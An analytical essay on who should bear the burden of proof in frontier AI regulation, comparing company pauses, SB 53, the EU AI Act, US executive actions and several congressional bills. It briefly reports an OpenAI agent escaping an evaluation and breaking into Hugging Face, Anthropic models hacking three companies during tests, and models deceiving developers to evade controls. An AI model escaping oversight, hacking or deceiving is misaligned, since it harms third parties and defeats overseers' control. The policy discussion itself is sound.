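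Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. According to Tech Trenches, the pause covers some newer models and lasts until the company has better filters against misuse. The default here is restraint, and the company has to satisfy itself about safety before it goes ahead. Its latest products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, had already come out on November 9.

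The six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model works the same way. The company is moving technical staff to safety and security, and setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches objects that the company alone decides what "satisfied" means. That is a fair criticism of the standard, but it applies equally to the 2025 decisions, when the company's own judgement led to a release.

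### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States*, a lawyer's guide for businesses. A framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment results.

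SB 53 doesn't require the assessments to reach any particular result. The state can fine a company that misleads the public or breaks its own framework, but the law gives officials no power to block a model over weak evidence. In evidence law terms, developers have a burden of production but no burden of persuasion. SB 53 is the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues wanted governments to adopt first.

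The value of such a rule depends on the quality of the documents companies write to comply with it. Zvi Mowshowitz complains on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy "for real". The reporting duty also has gaps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally count an event as a critical incident only if it causes actual harm, such as a death or the loss of property. The exception is a model using deception to evade its developer's controls, which counts even if no harm results. This is sensible, since such deception could be a warning of something worse.

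Other states are following California. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

The EU AI Act requires more. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The developer can contest this, but it has to supply the arguments, and the presumption stands if they are not good enough. This is similar to what Sachs proposed for strong precaution, except that the result is extra duties instead of a ban. The developer has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report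 serious incidents.

A voluntary code that most leading Western developers have signed explains how to meet these duties. The developer decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, allows a margin for uncertainty and justifies the release in a report to the Commission's AI Office. In principle, inconclusive evidence should therefore count against release, but the developer both sets the limit and is the first to apply it. The Commission does not approve models before release. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one afterwards, but that would be too late for a model whose weights anyone can download.

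### Licensing without a licence

The American government began to influence AI releases before it had rules for doing so. Early in 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because of the model's hacking abilities and a shortage of computing power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for when it would try. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have damaged its relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

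In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up an officially voluntary testing programme for frontier models. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball argues that the programme was compulsory in practice, because the administration soon cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Nobody knew what a company had to show to get permission, and Ball believes that included the officials who gave it. He expected them to keep refusing until they had a standard.

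Ball was right about the practice but too pessimistic about how long the refusals would last. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 around the start of July. It shared a draft of its standards with the companies later in July but had published nothing by the end of the month. A company could therefore get a refusal reversed without outsiders learning what evidence, if any, had changed officials' minds.

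In September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models, check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee these measures. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

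Ball accepts that the dangers are real and warned about them while working in the White House. He objects to holding models back until officials are satisfied, which is how drug approval works. In a 2025 public debate, he argued against drug-style licensing of AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Ball's 2026 essay gives several reasons for his objection.

One is financial. Companies recover much of what they spend on a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that window lasts six months, a two-month wait for approval uses up a third of it. Investors have also paid for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell their best models around the world, and Ball fears a market panic if they cannot. Avoiding these losses is part of B, the benefit of going ahead. The losses could easily outweigh a very small risk of a survivable cyberattack, but not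 a substantial risk of killing everyone.

Ball also argues that nobody can work out how to make AI safe just by thinking about it. Anthropic released Fable with very strict limits, and Ball thinks the company could have learned from public use how to loosen them safely. Releasing a model only to a few trusted companies produces some evidence, but those companies are unlikely to try what a criminal would. Ball compares AI with computer security, but security improved because people survived each breach and repaired the damage. His argument, like Gans's case for learning from use, therefore fails for a model whose first failure might be impossible to recover from.

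Ball's last reason is harder to answer. If officials hold back a powerful model, the public loses access to it while the developer, the government and a few large companies may still use it. He thinks a bad future is much more likely if only the already powerful have the best AI. A published standard would reduce officials' freedom to choose favourites, but while a model waits for approval, some people would still have access that the public lacks.

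### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would replace improvisation with written rules. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares them with a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn.

| Proposal | Who has to show what | If the evidence is inconclusive | Status in early December 2026 |
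|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer undergoes independent assessment, with no binding federal safety standard. The government has to identify a danger to stop a model. | The model can go ahead | Introduced in July with a Republican lead sponsor, who has not formally joined the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval before release, after independent evaluation | The model waits | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
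| SAFE AI Act | The model must meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the company test it | Depends on standards that officials have yet to write | Discussion draft of December 2, with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's draft | The government has to persuade a federal court that the model is dangerous | The model can go ahead | Confidential until Politico obtained it in October |

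None of these is law, and any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

MONITOR comes closest to requiring proof of safety first. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a stricter test, though her proposal is a framework and not yet a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release, and the largest companies would need permission from Congress to operate.

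Under FRONTIER, the government has to make the case for stopping a model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models had a dangerous ability. That finding would probably not be enough to justify a suspension, because it does not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

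Anthropic's draft sets a still higher standard. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would give no deference to the government's experts or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model on sale, so a judge who followed it literally would weigh only the harm of blocking.

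The company acted on a danger it could not rule out in its own model, but proposed that the government should have to prove danger. This difference can be defended, because a company can remove unnecessary filters the next month, whereas a government that blocks a model for political reasons could ruin a developer. Officials had also recently cut off Fable without a published standard. But a court could prevent politically motivated blocks even if the developer had the burden of proof, as it does under drug law.

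Several of these rules put very different losses under one definition of catastrophe. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets the minimum at 50 people or $1 billion, as do SB 53 and Anthropic's draft. Human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as that minimum. If a model's benefit is the same in both cases and small compared with the losses, the break-even probability for extinction is about 160 million times lower. A law that lets officials act only when a risk is imminent applies the same standard of proof to both. Legislators could keep a high standard for repairable harms and let officials act on much weaker evidence when the harm would be irreversible.

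The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed testing gate would have real force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing agency, had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. In June, Ball reported that officials had fired the agency's new head within days and told the remaining staff to stop work for much of the crisis over Mythos. Who suffers from a shortage of staff or tools depends on whether models can be released by default. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year, and the agency can properly test ten. The other ten wait, however safe they are, if models need approval, but go on sale untested if models can be released unless officials object.

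SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies, which should give them better evidence than a report written for outsiders. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary, however, could almost immediately begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model. Until the standards took effect, SAFE would therefore work mainly as a rule that danger must be proven before a model is halted.

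### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government regulate frontier models like aircraft. Independent testers would check every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

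Amodei says that Anthropic supported only transparency laws in earlier years because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a rule written too early could have missed them. He thinks Mythos ended that period by showing what AI could do to computer security. Waiting for such evidence before supporting stricter rules is defensible for hacking, because the danger was visible in weaker models before stronger ones arrived, but it is riskier for loss of control, because the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself.

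The essay is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. In one place, Amodei would block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden on the developer. In another, the government acts once it determines that a model poses unacceptable risks, which leaves a model on sale while the government is undecided. Anthropic's leaked draft uses this second rule. Aviation uses the first, since an airliner may not carry passengers without a certificate.

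Amodei's second essay on pacing, from November 30, moves closer to the aviation rule. WPXI reports that he would bar companies from training or deploying a model that passes certain levels of ability unless its safety and security have improved to match. The new ability would be the reason for restraint, and the developer would have to make those improvements to lift it. He also wants risk assessments before training and internal use, and evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees.

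Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that it would constrain anyone. The leading companies already test their models and hire outsiders to test them, and he thinks a determined company could game a risk report. He also reports that evaluators are not getting the full access they were promised, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect. His objection is persuasive if the rules require only that companies run tests. A test constrains a company when someone else decides what counts as passing. The FAA does this for aircraft, but FRONTIER would not do it for AI.

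Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor. Nobody has to prove anything during that time, and the company can continue afterward even if its evaluators have learned nothing. The wait has option value only if testers use it and can act on what they find. It would be more useful if the countdown paused whenever they reported an unresolved danger. The advantage of a simple delay is that a company can't satisfy it just by writing a good report.

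Amodei writes that AI may soon look less like an aircraft and more like material for nuclear weapons. Governments would then need harsher measures, he says, but he does not want to adopt them before the evidence supports them. He also observes that Congress can take several years to act. If he is right on both points, a law that regulates AI like aircraft could pass after the danger has changed, which is a strong argument against his own timetable. Legislators could reduce this risk by writing the harsher measures now and stating what evidence would bring them into force.

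### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark leads, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. This is a prove-safety-first test with a very high standard. The requirement of public support also answers Häggström's objection about consent, which none of the bills does.

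Critics can object that the condition amounts to a permanent ban. Scientists who disagree about whether the risk is 0.1% or 25% will not reach a consensus soon, and some of the evidence they want may come only from building the system. The statement also does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists. Supporters can answer that weaker models and theory would still provide evidence, and that a lack of agreement about a danger to everyone is itself a reason to wait. Their answer would be stronger if they described what evidence would satisfy them.

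The other difficulty is deciding which systems to ban. Developers may not know in advance that the next model will be superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence has to apply to something they can measure before training, such as computing power. The ban would then cover some systems that are not superintelligent, including systems that might have cured diseases.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, when they announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. WLRN quotes a summary that defines superintelligence partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Models already exceed most people at many mental tasks, so a court would have to decide how many tasks are enough to meet the definition, and a broad reading could cover models that people use today.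 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar promoted the bill again on November 30 as an answer to Amodei, arguing that slowing down is not enough.

The permanent ban assigns no burden of proof, because no evidence could lift it. That makes it harder to defend than the 2025 statement. If researchers found a way to make superintelligence safe, the bill would still ban it, even though the statement would allow it. Casar could reply that a later Congress can repeal the ban, whereas nobody can undo extinction. That is true, and it makes the ban less final than "permanent" suggests. But it leaves a later Congress to add a condition that Congress could write into the bill now.

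### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by burdening its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Drawing on long experience of company spin, Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

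A company can sincerely believe in a danger and still write rules that protect its business, so it is more useful to ask whom the rules would burden. Most of the rules exempt small developers. SB 53 imposes its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned at least $500 million in a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Start-ups, the usual victims of regulatory capture, would be exempt from both. But a company just above the thresholds would find compliance harder than Anthropic would.

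Anthropic's draft is better evidence for the charge of capture, though the capture is of a different kind. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they evaluate could pay them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and prevent the Commerce Department from writing stricter standards later. Weak rules that block stronger ones would suit every large developer, including those that never warned about the danger.

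After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. Public debate seems to have changed the company's position, which is a reason to continue the debate.

Trump's objection to the September calls for a slowdown is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that would ruin the companies are a poor way for them to gain an advantage. Neither objection is evidence about whether the models are dangerous. The possibility of regulatory capture is a good reason for people without a stake in the companies to write the standards and choose the evaluators, but it does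 not weaken the existing evidence of danger.

### Harm before release

Most of these rules apply the test when a company releases a model, but harm can come earlier. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues report that the agent used two models, one of them an unreleased internal prototype. MONITOR's approval requirement would not have applied to that prototype. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding.

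The Kill Switch Act might not have helped either, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during a test, with a model that was not available to others.

Suppose half of a model's risk arises before release. A perfect test at release could then remove at most the other half. It could even lead to a worse outcome if the model fails and the company keeps it and uses it to build the next one. The public would then lose the model's benefits and remain exposed to much of the danger.

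Some rules do apply before a model's public release. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. SAFE would have government evaluators test models before internal use and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues think that power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest capability threshold.

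The earlier the test, the less evidence there is. Before training, there is no model to examine. A developer can show that its computers are secure, predict the model's abilities from smaller ones and promise to stop for tests during training, but it cannot show that the finished model will be safe. A strict requirement to prove safety first would therefore ban training. It makes more sense to require proof of what a developer can demonstrate before training, such as protection against theft. Anthropic's delay fits this approach, since the company is waiting for better security and alignment methods, not for test results from a model that does not exist.

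Internal use is a better point for a demanding test. The model exists, so evaluators can study it, and nobody outside the company depends on it yet. A false alarm would still delay the release, and it could hold up safety research that needs the best available model. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses the delay to research by exempting work on alignment, safety and security. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides which projects count as safety work, so an evaluator would need to see what the model was doing during those two weeks to know whether the company had waited.
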